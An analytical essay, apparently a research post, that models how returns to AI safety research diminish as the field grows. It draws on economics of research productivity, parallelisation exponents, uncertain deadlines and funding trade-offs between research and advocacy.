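A steady supply of new easy problems prevents diminishing returns only if the field stays the same size. Suppose that every year brings a fresh list like Cotton-Barratt's, and that researchers finish with each list before the next one arrives. How far down the list they get then depends on how many of them are working that year, not on past work. A field that stays at 1,000 researchers can keep the same marginal return for decades, while on a fixed list the return would halve each time total work doubled. But if the number of researchers doubles and the supply of new problems doesn't, they have to move on to problems about twice as hard, and the marginal return falls by half.

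The marginal return holds steady only if the supply of new problems grows as fast as the field. If headcount grows by 40% a year and the supply doesn't grow, the marginal return after five years is 19% of its starting level. If the supply grows by 20% a year, perhaps because companies release more kinds of AI system and people use them for more things, it is 46%. Someone unaware of the new problems would estimate η at 0.46. The 20% is invented, but a growing supply of problems could explain a low measured η. In that case, returns would fall more steeply if AI progress slowed while the field kept growing.

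## What does the evidence show about how fast returns fall?

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep improving computer chips, crops and medicine. The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the progress in each field with the research effort behind it. The paper mostly measures effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less able researchers tend to earn less, so they count for less in this measure.

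### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020, *American Economic Review*) treat as steady growth of 35% a year. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. This factor depends on whose research one counts. It is 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 347 for Intel alone.

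For crops, the measure of progress was growth in yield per acre. For medicine, the measures were the number of new drugs approved in the United States and the years of life saved as death rates from particular diseases fell. Research spending is hard to break down by disease, so the measure of research effort for cancer and heart disease was the number of papers reporting clinical trials.

The last column below shows the implied steepness of the fall in returns, which is the yearly fall in output per unit of effort divided by the yearly growth in effort. This calculation assumes that the marginal return fell at the same rate as the average return.

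| Field | Growth in research effort per year | Fall in output per unit of effort per year | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 4.3% | 5.1% | 1.2 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1.0 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 7.8% | 9.9% | 1.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7.9% | 7.3% | 0.9 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.6 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
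| Cancer, 1975–2006 | 8.5% | 5.1% | 0.6 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 9.0% | 10.1% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The values average about 1, as one would expect with logarithmic returns. But the value for chips is 1 by construction, because when growth is constant, output per unit of effort has to fall exactly as fast as effort rises, whichever firms one counts. Any field that progressed steadily while its research effort grew will also give an η of 1.

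Some of the other values depend heavily on the years covered and how effort is measured. Up to 2007, effort on new drugs rose 9-fold and output per unit of effort fell 11-fold, which implies an η of 1.1. Adding a few later years that were good for drug approvals lowers it to 0.6. For cancer, measuring effort by all publications instead of clinical trials lowers η from 0.6 to 0.15. The crop figures count only research on better seeds. With research on pests and weeds included, the return on cotton research rises over time.

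Cancer research may be the most relevant case for a young field, because its productivity rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also considers whether new areas of research make up for the decline in old ones, as a supply of new problems might in AI safety. In the US economy as a whole, new industries such as semiconductors may have softened the decline, but they didn't prevent it. Even with the gains from those industries included, productivity growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that time, while productivity growth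 slowed by less than half.

### What Jones's equation adds

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, describes research with an equation in which new ideas depend on how many people are looking for them and on how many ideas people have already found. In the version that Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, it is roughly:

yearly percentage growth in K ∝ R^λ × K^(−β)

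R is the number of researchers and K is the research stock, measured by its results, such as chip density or economic productivity. The parallelisation exponent, λ, is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. A higher β means the difficulty of each further percentage gain rises faster as K grows.

When K and R both grow at steady rates, K's growth rate is λ/β times R's. Data on steady growth can therefore identify only the ratio of λ to β, which is about 0.3 for the US economy. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and get a β of 3.4. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) sets λ at 0.75 and uses a β of 2.4, which fits the data about equally well. If λ is 1, returns fall only because the easy ideas run out, but if it is 0.75, some of the fall is due to crowding. Separating the two effects requires a case where effort changed suddenly, as when the United States doubled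 the budget of its National Institutes of Health.

Research productivity can fall quickly over time even when β is low. It fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β in the study, at 0.2. Strong demand for better chips caused the number of researchers working on them to grow quickly, and their work produced a great deal of progress.

β is also different from η. If λ is 1, the equation implies that K is roughly proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of total research then multiplies chip density by 32, the economy's productivity by 1.22 and corn yields (where β is 7.2) by 1.10. Within each field, every doubling brings the same percentage gain. So if equal percentage gains count as equal progress, η is 1 whatever the value of β.

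Equal percentage gains may be the wrong measure of progress in AI safety, where people care about how much harm the research prevents. The table shows how η changes with the measure of progress when the equation and data stay the same.

| What counts as equal progress | Formula for η | η with the US economy's β (3.4) | η with corn's β (7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage gains in K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
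| Equal absolute gains in K | 1 − 1/β | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Equal cuts in harm, if harm is proportional to 1/K | 1 + 1/β | 1.29 | 1.14 |

In the last row, K could stand for the quality of the methods that keep AI systems safe. With a β of 3.4, each doubling of total research improves the methods by 22% and cuts risk to 82% of its previous level. If risk starts at 100%, the first doubling removes 18 percentage points, the second removes 15 and the third removes 12. Returns fall more steeply than in the logarithmic case because each doubling leaves less risk to remove. Nobody knows whether risk depends on research in this way, so the choice of row is a guess, and η ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 depending on that choice.

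### Ideas or results

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of new ideas from economic growth, so if growth stays at 2% a year, they treat the flow as constant. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) that growth also depends on things like regulation and competition between firms. Growth could stay at 2% even if researchers were finding more ideas than ever.

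Matching US patents to Census Bureau records covering all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 gives a more direct count of ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, but their share of all patents shrank from 63% to 55%, so a study limited to those firms would miss a growing share of patents.

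The link between a firm's spending and its patents also strengthened. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with an increase in its patents of about 2.5% at the start of the period and 4.7% by 2016. If the extra spending caused the extra patents, η for money within a single firm fell from about 0.74 to 0.52. Fort and colleagues warn that their estimates are not causal. A promising discovery may lead a firm both to raise its research budget and to file more patents.

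Citations from other firms and the number of breakthrough patents also rose relative to spending, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. This suggests that firms are not simply patenting more trivial ideas. Unpatented ideas could still be getting scarcer, as Fort and colleagues accept.

Their results cast doubt on Bloom and colleagues' explanation, but achieving the same growth in productivity still takes far more research spending than it used to. Measures based on outcomes are more relevant to a funder of AI safety who wants less risk and not just more papers. How the funder should respond to a low return depends on its cause. If researchers are running out of good ideas, more money for the same research won't help much. If they keep finding good ideas that AI companies don't adopt, it may be better to fund efforts to get companies to adopt them.

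### Large fields and their most cited papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined whether it is harder for new work to change a field when the field is large. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

In larger fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the top papers also changed less from year to year. Across all subjects, the correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the 50 most cited papers was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

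Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Readers with too many papers to get through may judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which makes unusual ideas harder to publish. There may also be so many new ideas that none gets enough attention to spread through the whole field.

They also measured how disruptive each paper was. A paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it builds on. The table shows the share and number of a field's papers that ranked among the most disruptive 5%.

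| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce more disruptive papers in total, but a hundredfold increase in papers brings only about seven times as many disruptive ones. If disruptive papers are a fair measure of progress, η is about 0.4 between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, and about 0.8 between 10,000 and 100,000. AI safety, with about 1,000 conference papers a year, is near the small end of that range. But if safety researchers compete for the attention of everyone in machine learning, the relevant field is much larger.

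Fields also tend to get larger as they get older, and age could explain the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that a new field might try many directions until it settles on a productive set of core ideas, which then attract more people. The famous papers would then be a cause of growth rather than a symptom of overcrowding. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for time, and experienced researchers cited famous papers more as their fields grew. Both findings support the overcrowding explanation, but the study can't rule out other causes.

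It's also doubtful that citations measure progress. Researchers may go on citing a standard method because it works, and a field that has found the right foundations shouldn't overturn them every few years. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades even though engineers had more and more papers to read. The study is better evidence that it's hard to get new ideas noticed in large fields than that progress in those fields has slowed.

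### AI software

AI research is closer to technical safety work than corn research is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Software here means nearly everything except the computer chips, including training methods and data. One measure of progress is how much less computing power it takes to reach the same performance.

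The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 6 months for both training and running models, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

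If research effort doubles every year, an assumption made here for simplicity, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort. In the US economy, productivity doubles about 0.3 times for each doubling of effort, while for chips the figure is 5. But if efficiency doubles every 14 months, the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, it doubles only 0.9 times for each doubling of effort, and Forethought's conclusion would be wrong.

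Researchers also had much more computing power for experiments during these years, so giving them all the credit overstates what extra researchers would add. But measuring only efficiency understates it, because that leaves out new capabilities, such as following instructions, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more than efficiency.

Safety researchers use many of the same tools, but their work may not bring similarly large gains because its results are harder to check. Someone who makes training cheaper can see the savings in the bill, while a safety researcher who finds a way to stop a model from deceiving people may not learn for years whether it works on more capable models. That delay makes it harder to build on successes and drop failures.

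### What funders say about AI safety

No published study appears to have measured output per AI safety researcher over time. The number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, divided by the field's headcount, rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2025. This doesn't show that returns increase sharply with the field's size, because most of those papers came from people outside the headcount, and a paper may do nothing to reduce risk. A useful measure would need to track the same goal every year, as corn yield does. One such measure might be the number of deliberately planted flaws a team can find in a standard set of models.

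Without such data, the best available evidence is what funders say about the next grant. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically recommend opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. One reason it gives is that some promising groups fall outside what Good Ventures wants to fund. Others, especially in policy, need a variety of donors to be credible, and many don't want to get most of their budget from one source. New funders might also notice good ideas that the existing ones have missed.

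This claim depends on who gives the money as well as on what it buys. Some groups limit the share of their budget that they take from Good Ventures, so an outside dollar can allow them to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a marginal Good Ventures grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and a group does 1.5. An outside dollar that draws in a second dollar does 3 units of good, but the second dollar would have done 1 unit in a marginal grant. The net gain is 2 units, so an opportunity that is 50% better per dollar can look twice as good to the outside donor.

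Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer, since it advises donors and wants more of them. It hasn't published the estimates behind the range. Still, it says that others can do several times better than its own grants, which it wouldn't say if it wanted to flatter those grants.

It also argues that AI safety as a whole has too little money, because climate philanthropy receives about 20 times as much. This is the neglectedness heuristic again, and it doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. The paper also says there are many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because better AI systems give researchers useful tools and partly because more qualified people want to work on safety. This is more informative, because if it is right, the marginal return may not have fallen as the field grew, and may even have risen, even if η is high.

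### Research and advocacy

Some donors argue that safety research now has plenty of money while political advocacy has too little. US law is one reason this could happen. Charities whose donors get a tax deduction can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Other non-profit groups can lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction, and private foundations have often avoided them. Large funders may also worry that paying for a political fight would hurt their reputation. Coefficient Giving mentions conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

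Because of the tax difference, advocacy has to do more good per dollar than research to match it. For an American who saves 35% in tax, giving $1 million to a research charity costs $650,000. If the donor gave that $650,000 to a lobbying group instead, the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the charity to match it.

People who argue that advocacy has better marginal opportunities often point out that AI companies spend far more on lobbying than safety groups do. A donor can infer from this how strong the opposition is, but not what the next dollar would achieve. If the side with the bigger budget usually wins, a small increase in safety groups' spending might change nothing. Outsiders also find it hard to tell which groups lobby well, because much of the work happens in private and the people who recommend particular groups usually favoured advocacy already.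 The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference.

If there is a gap, its size doesn't show how steeply returns fall, but the steepness affects how much money would close the gap. Suppose that the marginal dollar does three times as much good in advocacy as in research. Advocacy's marginal return would fall to the level in research at three times its present funding if η = 1, and at nearly 16 times its present funding if η = 0.4.

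### Different parts of the same field

Returns can fall steeply in one part of a field and hardly at all in another because people are looking for different kinds of ideas. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms used across computing, which found that for problems with very large datasets, close to half of the types of algorithm had hardly become more efficient over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter took less than a year to double. How much extra researchers achieved probably depended heavily on which problem they chose.

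Even if every part of a field has the same η, their marginal returns can differ because newcomers don't spread out evenly, and an average for the whole field would hide these differences. In a hypothetical field with 900 researchers and 100 advocates, where both kinds of work have logarithmic returns and would be equally valuable at equal size, the next advocate adds 9 times as much as the next researcher. If 1,000 more people join and all do research, the marginal return on research falls to 47% of its old level, while the return on advocacy doesn't change. If they all go into advocacy instead, the marginal return on advocacy falls to 9% of its old level, with no change for research.

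People would close such gaps if they could easily move to wherever they would add most. But a machine-learning researcher may be a poor lobbyist, and a foundation's rules may prevent it from paying for lobbying.

### What range is reasonable?

The evidence is compatible with an η for AI safety between about 0.4 and 1.3. The low end comes from disruptive papers in small fields, and the high end from corn and from the case where each doubling of research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining harm. Values between 0.7 and 1 seem most plausible, because values for older fields are mostly about 1 and there is some reason to expect returns to fall more slowly in a field as young as AI safety. This range depends on a judgement about which comparisons fit best, and a reader who trusts different ones could reasonably choose another value.

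If headcount grows by 40% a year and returns depend only on that year's headcount, the marginal return in 2030 would be 19% to 31% of its 2025 level for η between 0.7 and 1, and 11% for η = 1.3.

Evidence from other sciences may understate how fast returns to AI safety research fall, because economists tend to study fields that people kept investing in. A field whose returns fell so steeply that funders gave up probably won't have forty years of growing research budgets to analyse. The established fields also had steadier goals than AI safety does. A higher corn yield was as useful in 2009 as in 1969, but a safety method that works on today's AI systems may not work on later ones.

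The fields that Bloom and colleagues studied also grew much more slowly than AI safety. Their research effort mostly grew by 4% to 9% a year, and chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold. At 40% a year, AI safety would grow that much in less than nine years. If crowding and the strain of training newcomers also lower returns, figures from slow-growing fields could understate how fast returns to AI safety research will fall.

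## How much safety research can be done in parallel, and does that favour starting early?

Crowding and uncertainty about the deadline make the value of a year of safety research differ between 2026 and 2030. The deadline here is the date after which more safety research can't affect the outcome. If everyone knew that date, and returns fell only because easy problems run out, a year of research would be worth the same in both years.

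### If the deadline is known

In the simplest case, each researcher-year adds one unit to the stock of research, and only the total at the deadline, K, matters. With logarithmic returns, one more unit adds 1/K to the value of the research. If the field always grows by 40% a year, K is about 20,700 at the end of 2030, so an extra researcher-year adds 1/20,700 whether someone does it in 2026 or 2030.

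Dividing instead by the total at the time of the work would overstate the value of early work, because someone else would soon have solved the same easy problem. That total would be about 5,400 at the end of 2026, which would make a year of work in 2026 look almost four times as valuable as one in 2030.

The result doesn't depend on β, which is how quickly problems get harder in Jones's equation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a form of that equation in which K^β grows each year by an amount proportional to that year's number of researchers raised to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent. K at the deadline therefore depends on the sum of these yearly amounts, and their order makes no difference. When λ is 1, every researcher-year counts equally, whatever β is.

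### If the deadline is uncertain

Nobody knows the deadline, and work done in 2026 will meet more of the possible deadlines than work done in 2030. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be the end of 2027, 2030 or 2035, and that growth and the logarithmic returns are the same as before.

| When someone does the extra year of work | Deadlines it is in time for | Value (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
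| 2026 or 2027 | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | 100 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 2030 and 2035 | 30 |
| 2031 to 2035 | 2035 | 5 |

If we only counted the deadlines, the values would be 100, 67 and 33. The drop is much steeper because the field will have done only about 7,500 researcher-years of work by the end of 2027, compared with 111,000 by the end of 2035. One more researcher-year makes a far bigger difference to the smaller total. So early work benefits from the field being small only if the deadline arrives while the field is still small.

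The same thing happens if the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Putting off a year of work until next year loses value only in futures where the deadline comes this year. Those futures have a 10% probability but account for 36% of the work's value. Putting the work off for five years loses 89% of its value.

These figures depend on there being a real chance that the deadline comes soon. If it can't come before the end of 2029, a year of work in 2026 is worth no more than one in 2029, however uncertain the later dates are. The figures also depend on results being useful immediately. If companies take two years to adopt a new safety method, researchers have to finish it two years before the deadline. But people who work long before a deadline know less about what will be needed, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing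 existential risk* (2014).

### The premium from less crowding

If a year's output is proportional to the number of people working, L, to the power λ, one more person adds an amount proportional to L^(λ−1). With a known deadline, an early year of work then beats a late one by this factor:

(late headcount ÷ early headcount)^(1−λ)

| λ | 21% growth for ten years (6.7 times the people) | 40% growth for five years (5.4 times) | 40% growth for ten years (29 times) |
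|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the same reason, saving research for a last-minute push is wasteful, and Ord also warns against it. At λ = 0.6, a hundred people working for one year produce only 40% as much as ten people working for ten years, although both total 100 person-years.

### What is known about λ

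Researchers have mostly estimated λ by comparing patents with research effort, and none of the estimates concern AI safety. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects several. Studies by Kortum and by Hall and colleagues, using US patents, gave values between 0.12 and 0.34. Porter and Stern, using data from OECD countries, got values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending partly on how they allowed for ideas spreading between countries. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, also found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

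Estimates based on patents may understate λ. If a change in the law alters how many patents firms file without altering how much they discover, the link between effort and output looks weaker than it is. Data on whole economies don't rely on patents, but steady growth makes it hard to separate λ from β. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation that high, 67 yearly observations contain only as much information on λ as about three independent ones would. They add that in many fields the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing.

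People who build models of AI progress therefore choose a value for the exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that an AI company must quadruple the computing power it uses for capability research to double the speed of that research, which implies an exponent of 0.5. Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, but says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence.

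Forethought's other figure, 0.3, applies when the number of researchers grows but their computing power doesn't. Forethought attributes half of software progress to researchers' thinking and half to computing power for experiments, so it halves its λ of 0.6 rather than estimating λ again. Doubling both people and computing power speeds up research by 52%, but doubling only the people speeds it up by 23%. The difference matters for safety research that relies on large experiments. Over ten years of 21% growth, the early premium is 2.1 if computing power keeps pace with headcount and 3.8 if it stays fixed.

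For AI safety, a λ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75 seems plausible. The value of λ matters less when the deadline is uncertain. A low λ makes early workers more productive than later ones, but it also slows the growth of the field's total output, so the totals at early and late deadlines differ less. With logarithmic returns, steady growth and a constant yearly chance of the deadline, these two effects cancel exactly. At 40% growth and a 10% yearly chance, delaying a year of work by one year reduces its value by 36%, whether λ is 0.3 or 1.

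A better estimate would require an experiment. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from that of problems getting harder. The result would depend on how the agents work together. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents that shared results and took specialised roles wrote programs for graphics chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those written by agents working independently.

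### Work that has to happen in order

Even a λ that is accurate for some sizes of field can't hold for every size. At λ = 0.5, the formula implies that 13 million times as many people could do ten years of research in a day. Trammell gives the example of a factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could do all that in ten minutes.

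The number of steps that people must take one after another is the work's serial depth. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, is the simplest way to model it. If a share s of a job is strictly sequential and the rest divides perfectly, n workers finish it this many times as fast as one worker:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s, the share of the work that must be done in sequence, is 10%, a job that takes one person 100 years takes 100 people 10.9 years, and adding more people can't bring that below 10 years.

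| Workers | Speed-up | λ implied by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.03 |

The last column shows why λ measured in a small field could be much too high for a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that people may also do the most divisible tasks first, so that each newcomer finds work that is harder to share. But Trammell thinks human research has usually been short of researchers and money, not ways to divide the work. He is mainly concerned about huge numbers of AI researchers. A constant λ may be good enough for a field that grows from 1,100 people to 6,000.

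Serial depth and crowding favour an early start for different reasons. Suppose a line of research needs eight years however many people join. If the deadline is exactly ten years away, starting now is no better than starting in two years, but starting any later would miss the deadline. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of finishing is 43% if the work starts now and 35% if it starts in two years. Either way, someone should begin soon. But the work may only need a handful of people, so serial depth isn't a reason for the field's next 500 recruits to hurry.

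Ord lists serial depth among the reasons for doing research early, but it's the one he is least sure about. The examples he knew from the business literature covered a couple of years at most, so they don't support starting decades ahead. He cites Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the source of Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need teaching, and growing a team from 10 to 15 people raises the number of pairs who might need to keep each other informed from 45 to 105.

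Whether Brooks's law applies depends on how much work is left. Suppose ten people have 20 person-months of work to do, so they would finish in two months. Five more people join, and for the first two months they contribute nothing and each take up half of a colleague's time. After two months the team still has 5 person-months left, which takes all fifteen people another ten days. If the team had started with 60 person-months of work, the same five recruits would have cut the total time from six months to five.

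So people who could have helped a project by joining a little earlier can harm it by joining just before a deadline. But Brooks was writing about a single team working to one plan. AI safety consists of dozens of separate organisations, and a new group at one university doesn't have to slow down anyone at another.

### Does safety research divide worse than capabilities research?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that safety research is harder to do in parallel than capabilities research, which favours starting it early. He expected "Friendly AI" (FAI), meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, to require mathematical insights that build on one another, above all a theory of how an AI system could improve itself without changing its goals. He thought developers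 of unfriendly AI could more easily put together many separate pieces, and would gain more from raw computing power. He concluded that faster economic growth was probably bad, since it would speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Growth in both fields could leave safety research too little time. Suppose dangerous AI needs 10,000 researcher-years of work that can be divided perfectly, and 1,000 people are working on it, so it arrives in ten years. Safety needs five discoveries that must be made one after another and take two years each, so it is ready just in time. If the number of people in both fields doubles, dangerous AI arrives in five years, but safety still takes ten.

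The difference doesn't have to be this extreme. If λ is 0.75 for capabilities and 0.5 for safety, doubling both fields makes capabilities research 68% faster and safety research 41% faster.

Two objections in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* still matter. One is that researchers have found ways to share work that looks sequential. Peer review, for instance, has helped mathematicians explore new areas fairly quickly. The other is that chip research had so much money that it had probably used up most of the gains from parallel work, whereas safety research had very little and could still gain a lot from more people. The second objection was a good one when safety research was a tiny field, but it is weaker now that more than a thousand people work in it.

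The claim has become familiar but has little written support. In *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* (2020), someone who found the claim intuitive asked for an article explaining it. One answer quoted Yudkowsky's post, and another cited an interview in which Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, seemed to reject the idea.

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later put illustrative numbers on the argument in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy model, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to make it safe,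 even if researchers finish all 900 divisible person-years in exchange.

Soares chose such long pieces because he doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Another reason is that he thinks a field sometimes has to train a generation of researchers on flawed ideas before one of them can see what is wrong.

His numbers support an early start only for people who expect a late deadline. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a 25-year piece of work that starts now has a 7% chance of being finished in time. Someone who accepts both the 25-year estimate and the 10% annual risk should put more effort into slowing AI development, or into safety methods that don't need the missing theory. The model is also a poor argument for a large early field, because four people could in principle do all the long pieces.

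A sceptical comment on *A note about differential technological development* emphasises the period between when people understand roughly how human-level AI will work and when strong superintelligence arrives. If the most important steps can't begin until people have that understanding, years of earlier work do little to shorten them.

Capabilities research is also limited in how much can be done in parallel. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. Safety researchers who study finished models don't have to train them, but they may have to wait for someone else to do so.

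Soares agrees that experiments on the behaviour of current systems are much easier to divide among researchers than theory is. The disagreement is over whether those experiments can solve the safety problem. If they can, safety research may be about as easy to divide as capabilities research. If solving it also requires a new theory of how minds work, adding hundreds of experimenters will not produce that theory much sooner.

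### Theory, interpretability, evaluations and policy

Theory is the clearest example of work that is hard to divide among researchers, because they often can't state the next question until they have answered the last one. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* describes this as the main bottleneck in theoretical alignment and is a call for ways around it. One partial solution is for several people to attempt the whole research problem separately, which won't make any of them faster but can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But the attempts have to be different. Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers with the same biases, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

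Interpretability should be easier to divide among teams, because they can examine different models or different parts of one model. Soares can imagine many researchers making progress this way. Some of the work still has to happen in order, because teams often find a method's flaws only after applying it widely, and then someone has to invent a better one. Duplicated work is also a bigger risk in interpretability than in smaller areas, because so many people already work on it.

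Evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do dangerous things, are probably the easiest safety research to divide among teams. One team can test for help with cyberattacks while another tests for help with biological weapons. But testers have to wait for the model, and they have to test it again if its developer fixes a problem. Much of this work also goes out of date. A better testing method adds to the research stock, but the results for a 2026 model may be little help in judging a model from 2030. The value of those results depends on which model the team tests, and a team can't get ahead on them by starting early.

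In policy, people can work on different countries' laws at the same time, but the steps for each law mostly happen in order. Someone drafts it, legislators pass it, regulators write detailed rules and companies change what they do. Elections and parliamentary timetables set much of the pace. Extra staff may therefore do little to speed up a single law, and advocates who want rules in force by a certain date may have to start years before it.

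The premium on early work from less crowding depends on how fast an area is growing as well as on its λ. Theory may therefore be the hardest area to do in parallel without having the largest premium. Suppose theory has a λ of 0.3 and grows by 10% a year, while interpretability has a λ of 0.6 and grows by 60% a year. These numbers are guesses, but with a known deadline they would make a year of theory now worth 1.4 times as much as one in five years, and a year of interpretability now worth 2.6 times as much.

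## Does fast growth make returns fall faster?

Faster growth makes returns fall faster in calendar time. At 40% growth a year, the AI safety field would go from 1,100 people in 2025 to 5,900 in 2030. At 21%, it would reach 5,900 in mid-2034. If the marginal return depends only on headcount, it would fall to the same level in both cases, but almost four years sooner with faster growth. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return falls by 29% a year at 40% growth and by 17% a year at 21% growth.

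A field can keep making progress at a steady rate while its return per person falls. With logarithmic returns, a year's progress is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the research stock grows that year. A stock that grows by 25% every year adds 0.22 units of progress every year, and one that grows by 50% adds 0.41. After five years, the next unit of work adds 13% as much as at the start in the faster-growing field and 33% as much in the slower one, but the faster field has made 1.8 times as much progress.

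Progress is this steady only if η is 1. When the stock grows by 40% a year for five years, yearly progress ends up 66% higher if η is 0.7 and 40% lower if η is 1.3.

Fast growth can raise the marginal return at a given headcount, because the field has had less time to solve its easy problems. If returns fall only because the easy problems run out, and η is 1, the next person to join a field of 5,900 people adds about 1.6 times as much after steady growth of 40% a year as after 21%. So fast growth lowers returns at a given headcount only if expansion makes researchers less productive in some other way.

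### Who trains the newcomers?

The most obvious problem with fast growth is training, because the faster a field grows, the fewer experienced people it has for each newcomer. The table assumes that growth has been steady for years and that nobody leaves.

| Growth in headcount per year | Share with under two years in the field | Share with at least five years | First-year newcomers per person with at least five years |
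|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 32% | 39% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 49% | 19% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 75% | 3% | 16 |

Departures make the field even less experienced. If the field grows 40% a year and 10% of people leave each year, regardless of experience, 59% of the people in it have been there for under two years and only 11% for at least five.

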